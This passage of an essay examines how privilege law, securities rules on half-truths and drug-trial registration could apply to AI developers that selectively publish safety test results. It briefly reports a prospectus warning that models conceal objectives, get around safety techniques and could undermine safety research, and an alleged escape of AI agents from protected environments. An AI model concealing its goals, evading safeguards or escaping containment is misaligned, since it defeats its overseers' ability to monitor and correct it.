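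The judges were deciding what von Bulow's opponents needed for a fair trial, not whether it is acceptable to mislead people who buy a book. But the decision shows that the fairness test, as courts now apply it, protects the other side in a lawsuit and not the public, so customers who rely on a one-sided system card need some other remedy, such as the law on half-truths. The district judge's broader view would have suited AI safety claims better, although it would also have made it risky for anyone to discuss their own case in public.

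A suggestive statement inside a lawsuit may not be enough to open a record either. Harry Barko, who had worked for the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), accused it of inflating costs and accepting kickbacks on military contracts in Iraq. KBR had already looked into the matter through an internal process that its law department oversaw, and it claimed privilege for the results. The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2015) describes what KBR then told the trial court:

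- It had a duty to notify the government if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a kickback.
- It had made such reports in the past.
- It had investigated the conduct that Barko complained of.
- It had made no report to the government afterwards.

The district judge thought KBR was inviting the court to conclude that the investigation had found nothing. He had read the investigation documents in private and saw "major discrepancies" between them and the testimony of KBR's witness. He ordered KBR to produce the documents. KBR offered to withdraw the statements, but he refused to cancel the order unless the company gave up its defence of the whole case.

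The appeals court overturned this order too. Under that court's case law, a general statement that a lawyer has examined a matter does not waive privilege, and KBR had never said what its investigation found. KBR was also asking for judgment without a trial. A judge deciding such a request must draw reasonable inferences in favour of the other side, so the implied message could not properly have helped KBR.

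Barko had also argued that KBR's witness opened the documents to disclosure by reading them to prepare for his testimony. The judges rejected this too. Jones Day's *DC Circuit Prevents Disclosure of KBR's Internal Investigation Materials Again* (2015) explains that accepting the argument would let an opponent defeat the privilege for almost any internal investigation just by demanding testimony about whether the investigation was privileged.

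An AI developer could make the same kind of statement. It might say that its policy is to delay any model that fails a security review, that it follows this policy, that its lawyers reviewed the new model, and that the model launched on time. Most readers would conclude that the model passed. Under the KBR decision, those statements would probably not force the developer to disclose the review, even if a judge had read it and could see that the model had failed.

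The appeals court accepted this kind of risk because it thought companies would investigate themselves less if they could not predict what would stay private. Economists similarly worry that compulsory disclosure could discourage product testing. The argument is plausible for an investigation of suspected fraud, which a company may have little other reason to put in writing. It is weaker for most AI evaluations, since developers also need the results to build and sell their models.

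### Showing a regulator and nobody else

A developer may be willing to show a government agency a report that it would not show a competitor or someone suing it. Under the doctrine of selective waiver, a developer that shows a privileged report to an agency can still claim the privilege to withhold it from everyone else.

The doctrine comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith*, which a three-judge panel decided in 1977 and the full court reheard in 1978. Diversified sold copper. After evidence emerged that it might have kept a slush fund to bribe its customers' purchasing agents, its board hired a law firm to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, subpoenaed the law firm's report, and Diversified handed it over. A customer called Weatherhead then sued, alleging that Diversified had bribed its employees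 to accept inferior copper, and asked for the report too.

The full court held that Diversified had made only a "limited waiver" because it had given the report to the SEC in a separate, nonpublic investigation. The judges feared that a stricter rule would discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them. They noted that Weatherhead could still question Diversified's employees and examine its business records. One judge, who dissented in part, wrote that disclosures by the SEC had by then given Weatherhead everything it originally wanted. Limited waiver preserves a company's privilege against other litigants, but it does not prevent an agency from publishing what it has learned.

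No other federal appeals court has adopted the doctrine in full. The table compares the Diversified case with five later ones.

| Case | What the government received | Promise of confidentiality | Privilege or work-product protection against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diversified* (Eighth Circuit, 1978) | Law firm's report on suspected bribery | None noted, but the investigation was nonpublic | Kept |
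| *Westinghouse* (Third Circuit, 1991) | Law firm's findings on alleged bribes in the Philippines | Yes, from the Justice Department | Lost |
| *Steinhardt* (Second Circuit, 1993) | Lawyers' memorandum on trading in US Treasury notes | No | Lost |
| *Columbia/HCA* (Sixth Circuit, 2002) | Internal audits of Medicare billing | Yes | Lost |
| *Qwest* (Tenth Circuit, 2006) | About 220,000 pages of protected documents | Yes | Lost |
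| *Pacific Pictures* (Ninth Circuit, 2012) | A lawyer's files from a dispute over rights to Superman | Yes | Lost |

The Second Circuit left some room for exceptions in *Steinhardt*, such as when the company and the agency had agreed to keep the material confidential. The Sixth Circuit rejected that exception in *Columbia/HCA*.

The main argument for selective waiver is that agencies learn more when companies can show them privileged records without losing the privilege against others. *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* notes that the SEC filed a brief supporting the doctrine in *Saito v. McKesson HBOC*. Judge Danny Boggs, who dissented in *Columbia/HCA*, argued that private litigants lose nothing by it, because the choice was between showing the record to the government alone and showing it to no one.

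Most appeals judges have not been persuaded. The Third Circuit reasoned in *Westinghouse* that privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, not to make companies frank with agencies. The Sixth Circuit objected that a company could show a record to one opponent and refuse it to another. *Selective Waiver in the Era of Privilege Uncertainty* adds that a federal law on the subject could interfere too much with enforcement by state attorneys general. That would matter for AI because states have passed some of the main laws on it.

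Some evidence also supports the opponents. Westinghouse and Qwest both gave their records to the government even though the courts had not settled whether privilege would survive. The judges in *Qwest* saw little sign that companies would stop cooperating without that assurance. But these companies were under investigation and hoped for lenient treatment. An AI developer that volunteers a report to a government testing institute has less to gain, so even a small legal risk might deter it.

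The committee of judges and lawyers that drafted Rule 502 considered a provision on selective waiver, which would let a company give privileged documents to government investigators and still withhold them from others. *Selective Privilege Waiver and Proposed FRE 502* (Rosenblatt, 2006) reported that the committee planned to seek public comment on a draft covering such documents. Many lawyers opposed selective waiver because they expected agencies to demand privileged material more often if handing it over seemed safe. The committee dropped the provision and left the question to Congress, which passed the rule without it.

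Rule 502(d) gives similar protection in a different way. McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers* points out that a federal court can order that a disclosure in one case does not waive privilege in others, even though the rule's drafters had rejected selective waiver. Correll (2013), in *The Troubling Ambition of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d)*, considers this power worrying and largely overlooked.

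A court can make such an order only for disclosures connected with a case already before it. A developer that a federal agency has sued could therefore ask for protection, but one that approaches a testing institute on its own initiative could not. If the aim is to encourage early warnings, the developer that comes forward voluntarily should have the stronger claim to protection.

Congress has gone further in particular industries. Since 2006, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) has let anyone who gives privileged information to a banking regulator as part of its supervision keep the privilege against everyone else. Bank examiners need regular access to internal records, and without this protection a bank would have a reason to argue over each privileged document. The provision helps the regulator see more, but it doesn't give depositors or investors any more information.

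Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialised patient safety organisation, and in most circumstances a patient who sues cannot obtain that analysis. This privilege does not cover the patient's medical chart or other original records. Hospitals and patients have disputed which records it covers. In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court refused to let a hospital use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to make.

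The hospital law is the more useful comparison for AI because it separates analysis from facts. A similar law could protect an engineer's candid memo on why a filter failed, while leaving the failure rate and the test log open to a court. A privilege for everything a developer sent to a regulator would be riskier because, if it also covered the original logs, a developer could keep adverse results from litigants by submitting them to the regulator.

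### Privilege over AI test results

Most AI evaluations are probably not privileged. Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot make a fact secret by telling its lawyer about it. A log that engineers produce while deciding whether a model is ready for release is an ordinary business record. Someone who sues the developer can request the log if it is relevant, without having to prove that the developer waived privilege.

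For AI, the fairness test is mainly useful as a guide for deciding what else a reader needs to see. The courts' power to order disclosure is of limited help to the public, because somebody must first have grounds to sue, and a judge may then keep commercially sensitive documents sealed.

In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke explain how developers can bring some tests within legal privilege. No court had ruled on privilege for AI red-teaming when they wrote, but they thought it would probably apply if lawyers directed the tests in order to give legal advice and the company shared the results with only a small group.

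One proposal is to use two separate tracks, one for ordinary product testing and another for legal risks. It follows the example of the retailer Target, which carried out two investigations after a theft of customer data. A court accepted that the investigation directed by Target's outside lawyers was privileged. An AI developer that copied this approach would have its outside law firm hire the red team, state the legal purpose in the contract, and use a different contractor from the one that did the business testing.

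Courts are more likely to accept that a test had a legal purpose if it concerns a specific law, such as copyright or employment discrimination law. General performance tests are harder to protect. Courts could rule either way on tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, because these tests concern public safety but also possible lawsuits and compliance with new AI laws.

The district judge in the KBR case originally denied the privilege because regulations and company policy required KBR's investigation, but the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in 2014. A developer might therefore claim privilege for a test that the law required, if obtaining legal advice was also a significant purpose. According to Eichen and colleagues, most courts are stricter and ask whether legal advice was the primary purpose.

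Even a successful claim of privilege would protect only the report and the communications around it. An opponent's lawyer could still ask an employee under oath whether the model had given working instructions for a weapon, even if the employee knew this only from the privileged report. But the lawyer would need to know enough to ask the question, and the employee's answer from memory would be much less detailed than a table of 200 attempts.

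This secrecy could also make the model less safe. Eichen and colleagues advise developers to show privileged results to as few employees as possible, and only to those who need them to deal with the legal risks. The engineers who can repair a filter would presumably qualify, but colleagues building the next model may not, and they might then repeat the mistake.

Eichen and colleagues' advice on publication is more troubling. They warn that disclosing some of the test material, or even a summary, could waive privilege for the underlying findings. They consider it safest to give regulators and the public nothing from such tests, or to keep any disclosure as minimal and general as possible. If developers followed this advice, which may be sensible for a client who fears a lawsuit, readers would get nothing or a vague summary. The fairness test penalises a company for disclosing a misleading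 part of a record, so a company can avoid the penalty by disclosing none of it.

The legal risk may be smaller than this advice implies. A developer that publishes material on a website normally waives privilege only for that material, at least in courts that follow the von Bulow approach. For disclosures to federal agencies, Rule 502(a) limits wider waiver to selective and misleading uses. A developer that publishes a fair summary, including the bad results, gives a court little reason to order further disclosure. Fear of waiver is therefore a weak reason to leave adverse results out of a system card.

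In 2025, OpenAI lost a dispute over privilege in a copyright case. Authors were suing the company for training its models on pirated copies of their books, and wanted to know why it had deleted datasets made from LibGen, an illegal online library. OpenAI first said that it had deleted the datasets because it was not using them. When the authors asked for evidence about this, the company replied that its reasons were privileged (D'Angelo, 2025, *In Re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

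The court found two grounds for waiver. First, OpenAI had given a reason and then claimed privilege over it, which made its position a "moving target". The court doubted that the reasons were privileged at all, because privilege does not protect facts. Second, OpenAI denied that it had infringed copyright wilfully. This put its state of mind in dispute, and the court would not let OpenAI argue this while withholding evidence that might contradict it. OpenAI had promised not to rely on any particular privileged communication, but the court considered this irrelevant.

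The court ordered OpenAI to produce its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion. The plaintiffs had also argued that OpenAI lost the privilege by using its lawyers to further a crime or fraud. The court rejected that argument for lack of evidence, partly because the communications came after any possible misconduct.

OpenAI went further than KBR, which had said only that it had investigated and made no report. OpenAI gave an explanation and also defended its own good faith. However, the OpenAI ruling is a weaker precedent because it came from a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's decisions on such matters if they are clearly wrong.

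The same reasoning could apply to safety tests. Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack, and the victims sue. If the developer argues that it honestly believed its safeguards were adequate, the victims could ask for what its lawyers told it about the red-team results. If it argues that the safeguards met a reasonable standard, without mentioning what it believed, it has a better chance of keeping those communications private.

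## Securities law on half-truths, equal access and performance claims

American securities law, unlike the courts' fairness test, covers what a company says outside court, such as in a press release, on a website or in an interview, if the statement could affect people trading its shares. It exists to protect investors, but several of its rules address half-truths more directly than anything in evidence law.

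A hypothetical case shows which rules would catch a misleading safety claim. A developer runs four trials to measure its model's biological uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous laboratory task with the model than with an internet search. In each of the first three trials, two of five people succeed with the model and two of five without it. In the fourth, 12 of 20 succeed with the model and 7 of 20 without it. The developer withholds the fourth trial's results and announces, "Our model showed no meaningful biological uplift."

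### Half-truths and pure omissions

The main American rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Part (b) forbids a company to make a false statement of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact needed to keep the company's statements from being misleading. The rule covers private companies such as Theranos, against which the SEC used it in 2018. Theranos had raised more than $700 million with false claims about its blood tests.

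In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court settled how far the ban on omissions extends. A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a heavy fuel oil that typically contains about 3% sulphur. In 2016, the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit that would take effect in 2020, which Macquarie did not discuss in its offering documents. In February 2018, Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and the company's shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that another SEC rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to report known trends likely to affect its income, and that breaking that rule was enough for a fraud claim.

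The justices unanimously disagreed. They defined a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning, and a half-truth as a true statement that leaves out critical qualifications. Of the two, Rule 10b-5(b) covers only half-truths, because a court has to identify a statement before it can ask whether an omission made it misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion illustrates the difference with a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake and one who tells them he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company for breaking Item 303 itself.

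The uplift announcement is a half-truth because the developer chose to speak about biological uplift but omitted the fourth trial, which undermines its statement. If the developer had said nothing about biology, investors would have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule had required it to report the trial.

A 200-page system card with no section on biology is harder to classify. The developer could call the gap a pure omission, while an investor could argue that the card as a whole implied coverage of every major risk. The Court expressly declined to say when a statement counts as a half-truth, so a developer that calls its testing "comprehensive" takes a bigger legal risk than one that only lists its tests.

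### Opinions that leave out contrary facts

The developer might reply that "no meaningful uplift" is an opinion, since people can disagree about what is meaningful. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) limits that defence. Before selling shares, Omnicare, which ran pharmacy services for nursing homes, filed a registration statement describing the company to potential buyers. In it, Omnicare said it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued, alleging that one of Omnicare's own lawyers had warned that a contract carried a heightened risk of liability.

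The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead by omitting facts about its basis. Investors who read "We believe our conduct is lawful" expect the company to have made a proper legal inquiry and not to be ignoring contrary advice from its lawyers.

A company does not have to mention every contrary fact. In the Court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts. Leaving out those doubts would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer was right. A company can also protect itself by explaining the basis for its opinion or admitting how tentative it is.

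The adverse uplift trial had 40 of the 70 participants, so it resembles the advice of a senior partner more than that of a junior lawyer, even though the other three trials were favourable. Leaving it out might still be harmless if it had used a faulty scoring sheet. A court would have to know the quality of each trial to decide, but an investor must identify specific missing facts before getting access to the developer's files. The Court admitted that this is "no small task for an investor".

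Industry customs also affect whether an opinion is misleading, because the Court expects investors to read it in light of "the customs and practices of the relevant industry". In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* to a drug company that had expressed optimism about a multiple sclerosis treatment without revealing that regulators had criticised the design of its trials. The company won, partly because its sophisticated investors knew the design and could expect regulators to raise such concerns. If everyone knew that AI developers published only their best runs, an investor would find it harder to argue that publishing a best run was misleading.

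Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research probably gave investors no claim, even though it left out uncertainty that mattered for safety. Under *Omnicare*, a court would probably accept the statement because it matched the company's central estimate. Investors would also struggle to show that the omission had cost them money.

### Adverse reports without statistical significance

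The developer might also offer the excuse that the fourth trial proved nothing. A result of 12 out of 20 against 7 out of 20 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because chance alone produces gaps of that size fairly often.

In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a drug company's argument that reports of harm could not be material because they were too few to be statistically significant. Matrixx earned about 70% of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy. Medical professionals had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, but Matrixx played down the risk in public, and investors sued.

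The Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance a cut-off for materiality, noting that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, emphasises a Matrixx press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, when the company had run no studies of the problem. The firm adds that companies need not disclose every adverse report, and that statistical significance remains relevant.

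The uplift announcement has a similar flaw. A trial with five people in each group could detect only a very large effect, so the three favourable results were weak evidence of safety. The developer treated its failure to find an effect in the small trials as evidence that there was none, then dropped the only trial large enough to suggest otherwise.

### What an investor has to prove

An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5(b) has to prove six things:

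1. The company made a false statement or half-truth about a material fact.
2. It intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth.
3. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

State of mind is often the hardest element to prove. Since 1995, Congress has required investors to include facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind. The Supreme Court has held that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. An email in which executives discuss the fourth trial and agree to leave it out would probably be enough. The claim could fail if the people who wrote the announcement had never heard of the trial, which gives developers a reason not to tell their press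 offices about such trials.

Reliance is easier to prove for widely traded shares, because courts presume that the market price reflected the company's public statements. The investor must still show that the truth, once it came out, lowered that price. The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss in its own cases.

Buyers have a much stronger claim if the same sentence appears in a registration statement. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable even for an innocent mistake. It covers half-truths and also pure omissions of facts that the rules require the company to include. Damages are based on how far the share price fell from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Suppose someone pays $80 a share and sells at $60 after the fourth trial leaks. If the company proves that $14 of the fall came from a general market decline, it owes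 $6 a share.

### Equal access under Regulation FD

Securities lawyers use "selective disclosure" to mean something different, which is a company telling some investors something important before telling everyone else. In 2000, the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* introduced Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") to stop this. The regulation covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC, but exempts foreign ones such as Alibaba.

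The SEC's *Regulation FD* (2000) applies when a company's senior official, or an employee who regularly deals with investors, discloses material information that is not yet public. The recipient must be a market professional, such as a broker or fund manager, or a shareholder likely to trade on the information. The company must then publish the information "simultaneously" if the disclosure was intentional and "promptly" if it was not. Promptly means within 24 hours of a senior official learning of the disclosure, or by the start of the next day's trading in New York if that is later. The company does not have to publish if the recipient owes it a duty of confidence, as its lawyers do, or has expressly agreed to keep the information confidential.

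If a listed developer's head of research privately described the fourth trial to a fund manager, and the trial was material, Regulation FD would require the developer to publish it. The regulation would not require publication if nobody mentioned the trial to an investor. The developer could also show the trial to an external evaluator such as METR without having to publish it, because the evaluator is not a market professional and would normally have signed a confidentiality agreement.

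SEC staff guidance allows a company to privately confirm its own public forecast to selected people, unless the confirmation conveys something new and material. A private remark that the uplift announcement "still holds" might convey such information if months had passed since the announcement.

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD. In 2022, AT&T agreed to pay $6.25 million after the SEC accused three of its employees of privately steering analysts at about 20 firms towards lower revenue forecasts.

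Studies of the regulation's early years found benefits and costs. Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang reported in 2003 that companies published more forecasts than before, and that share prices seemed to anticipate earnings at least as well. Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov found in 2004 that analysts' output moved share prices 28% less, which suggests that analysts had lost some of their private tips. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found that small companies paid more to raise money, particularly if their information was complex. The regulation took effect during the dot-com crash, so researchers could not fully separate the effects of the two.

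The finding about complex information is the most relevant to AI evaluations. If a developer had to publish everything it showed to any outsider, it might show outsiders less. Regulation FD's exception for confidentiality agreements partly avoids this problem, but it leaves the public dependent on whoever signed the agreement.

### Performance claims by investment advisers

An investment adviser that advertises only its best results resembles a developer that publishes only its best runs. The SEC adopted its current marketing rule for advisers in December 2020 and has required compliance since November 2022. The rule forbids advisers to include or exclude performance results, or to choose time periods, in a way that is not "fair and balanced". Advisers must also have a reasonable basis for believing that they can substantiate every material factual claim if the SEC asks.

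The rule adds specific requirements for the most common tricks:

- An advertisement that shows returns before fees must show returns after fees at least as prominently.
- Except for private funds, results must cover the past one, five and ten years, or the portfolio's lifetime if it is shorter.
- An adviser that shows an extract, meaning the results of some investments from a portfolio, must provide the results of the whole portfolio or offer to do so promptly.
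- An adviser that shows the results of one portfolio must include others with a similar strategy, unless leaving them out makes the advertised results no better in any material way.

In its first case under the rule, in August 2023, the SEC accused Titan, an online adviser, of advertising a return of up to 2,700% a year on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had assumed that the strategy's growth in its first three weeks would continue for a year. It paid more than $1 million to settle this and other charges.

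The three small uplift trials are an extract from a set of four. Under a similar rule for AI, the developer would have to supply all four, in which 18 of 35 people (51%) succeeded with the model and 13 of 35 (37%) without it. Few people would summarise that as no uplift. These invented trials can be pooled because they used the same task. Real evaluations often differ in their prompts, participants and tools, so a developer could argue that the adverse trial belonged to a different portfolio.

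The marketing rule covers only investment advisers, so it would not apply to an AI developer, even one with listed shares. In March 2024, the SEC relied partly on this rule when it fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The developers of the AI models that advisers use have no equivalent duty.

### Equal prominence for standard figures

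Companies also often publish profit figures that leave out certain costs. American accounting standards, known as GAAP, define how to calculate profit, and companies call their own versions "adjusted" or "non-GAAP". Since 2003, SEC rules have required a company that publishes an adjusted figure to give the closest standard figure and explain the difference. In filings and earnings releases, the standard figure must be at least as prominent as the adjusted one.

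ADT, a home security company, paid a $100,000 penalty in 2018 for putting adjusted earnings in its headline summaries without giving the standard figures equal prominence. Under SEC staff guidance, an adjusted figure can also mislead if a company removes one-off losses but keeps one-off gains. A developer would do much the same if it discarded every failed evaluation as a software fault but never checked the successful ones for faults.

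Anthropic's finances show why readers benefit from having both adjusted and standard figures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026, but also mentions an accounting loss of $80 billion. Mowshowitz considers the company profitable and attributes the loss to a rise in the value of Anthropic's stock, which forced it to revalue certain notes. The standard figure was arguably less informative here, but readers who see both can look for the reason they differ.

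This approach would work for the uplift announcement only if a standard uplift trial existed. The developer could then publish its preferred result, as long as the standard result appeared beside it in the same size of type. AI safety has no equivalent of GAAP, so a developer can choose both the test and how to present the score.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Investors who bought in the offering can sue under Section 11 over anything misleading in the registration statement. Anthropic must also file annual and quarterly reports and comply with Regulation FD and the rules on adjusted figures. Because its shares trade on a large public market, investors can more easily prove reliance on a system card or blog post.

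None of these rules requires Anthropic to publish a system card or to report every safety test. The SEC does not check safety claims either. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended registration statement filed two days before the listing, notes that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Outside shareholders cannot force fuller disclosure by a vote, because a special share controlled by the company's founders carries 50.1% of the voting power on most matters.

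The prospectus openly describes some safety problems. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also warned that its models increasingly do its safety research and could undermine it by misbehaving. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus still downplays the danger "quite a lot" and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

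A warning that something "may" happen can be a half-truth if it has already happened. In March 2018, Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside apps for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure could attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed, without mentioning the fault. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

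This is probably the most useful precedent for AI safety claims. If Anthropic's own tests had already shown a decline in its ability to measure alignment, the word "may" in its prospectus could be misleading in the same way, though no public evidence suggests that they had.

The effect of these rules also depends on what else a company sells. Zicam brought in most of Matrixx's revenue, so a threat to Zicam was clearly material. A failed safety test could be just as material to Anthropic, which depends on its models. The same result might be immaterial to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, or to SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

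Google, Meta and Microsoft were subject to these rules long before Anthropic. OpenAI was still a private company in September 2026, when Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named the law firms working on its planned offering. DeepSeek is also private. Rule 10b-5 applies if private companies mislead people who buy their shares, but Regulation FD and the rules on adjusted figures generally don't apply to them.

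### Lawsuits over AI claims

Investors have begun to sue over AI, though the cases concern products, costs and copyright more than safety tests. *Alphabet Investors Sue Over Gemini 3.5 Pro Delay* (Levine, 2026) describes a proposed class action over Alphabet's statements that it would launch the model in June 2026. The investors allege that training results were disappointing at the time. *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026) covers a pension fund's claim that Microsoft concealed problems with its Copilot assistant and the strain AI demand was putting on its cloud business.

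Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a third case, in which shareholders accuse Alphabet's directors of ignoring warnings about unlawful training data. The claims in all these cases are allegations. The Gemini case resembles the uplift example because the investors compare a company's public claims about a model with its private results. If they win, lawyers could make the same argument about a safety test that delayed a launch.

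People who own no shares have to rely on laws other than securities law. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments in July and that the company took days to notice. The groups are asking for a court order, not damages. State laws on AI safety statements and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over deceptive practices also protect non-investors.

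### Harm that shareholders do not bear

Securities law could miss a serious safety problem even if it were perfectly enforced, because materiality depends on what matters to an investor. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its likely size, in light of the company's activities as a whole. A small chance of disaster can therefore matter much less to shareholders than to the public.

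Suppose the withheld trial shows that the chance of someone using the model to kill a million people in the next year is 1 in 10,000, when investors had assumed 1 in 100,000. The difference of 9 in 100,000 amounts to 90 additional expected deaths. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and such an attack would bankrupt it, shareholders' expected loss is $90 million, or 0.009% of the company's value. Share prices move by more than that in an ordinary minute. At $10 million per life, close to the values American regulators use, the public's expected loss is $900 million.

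The gap exists because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It would be wider if investors took the adverse result as a sign of a powerful model and bought more shares. Someone who lost a relative in the attack could not sue under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court allows only buyers and sellers of a security to do so.

The calculation leaves out some costs that investors do notice, such as those from delays, new regulation and scandal if the withheld trial becomes public. Alphabet's settlement over Google+ shows that these costs can be large. But they depend on someone discovering the omission, so the better a company hides a result, the lower the expected cost.

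Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for treating AI's risks, including catastrophes and job losses, as possible harm to Anthropic. About 30% of the prospectus concerns risks. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti finds that its disclosures describe effort more than results.

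A second document would cover the right harms, but Anthropic would write it. The company could leave the fourth trial out of both documents unless the law also applied the half-truth standard to the second one and allowed someone other than a shareholder to enforce that standard.

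## What compulsory reporting did for medicines and chemicals

Shareholders can sue over a withheld result only after someone discovers it. For medicines and chemicals, governments have tried to prevent companies from withholding results by requiring them to list certain studies in a public register, publish results by a deadline, or report alarming findings to a regulator. These rules are old enough that researchers have measured some of their effects.

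### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with favourable results to be published more often than others. Measuring it requires a list of every study, published or not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new medicines, because it receives the plans of mid-stage and late-stage trials before they begin, and companies seeking approval must submit the results of all of them.

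In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the trial's main measure, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive, and three appeared as negative. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

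The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the benefit in the FDA's data was 10% smaller than the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. Every drug was overrated, but by different amounts, so doctors comparing two of them could have picked the less effective one.

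Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The table gives each drug's benefit over placebo in standard deviations. The 2022 paper classifies one more of the older trials as negative than the 2008 paper did, and counts it as accurately reported.

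| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Exaggeration | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Journals accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs. Reporting was worst for vilazodone, whose two positive trials appeared in journals while its five negative ones did not, so readers of the published trials could not tell that the drug had failed more often than it had succeeded.

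Two negative trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, were published only in a single article that combined them. The article also replaced the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. With these choices, it found a statistically significant benefit, which it reported in its summary. The disappointing results of the individual trials began on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues calculated that even the combined result would not have been significant under the planned method. The article would still have satisfied a rule that required only that each trial be published somewhere.

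Turner and colleagues think new rules on registration and reporting played a major role in the improvement. But makers of antidepressants had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials, and might have improved their reporting anyway. The group of newer drugs is small, and the exaggeration for them disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved.

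### Registering a trial before the result

Prospective registration means recording a planned study and its measures before anyone knows the result. It lets outsiders notice when researchers never report a trial's results. Researchers also commit to a primary outcome, the measure they will judge success by. Without that commitment, a team could measure 20 things and report whichever one improved. If the drug did nothing and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

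The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. Leading medical journals then announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and Turner and colleagues report that registration rose 73% in five months of 2005. In the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, Congress made registration compulsory for many trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that the sponsor must register such a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The sponsor must also post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome.

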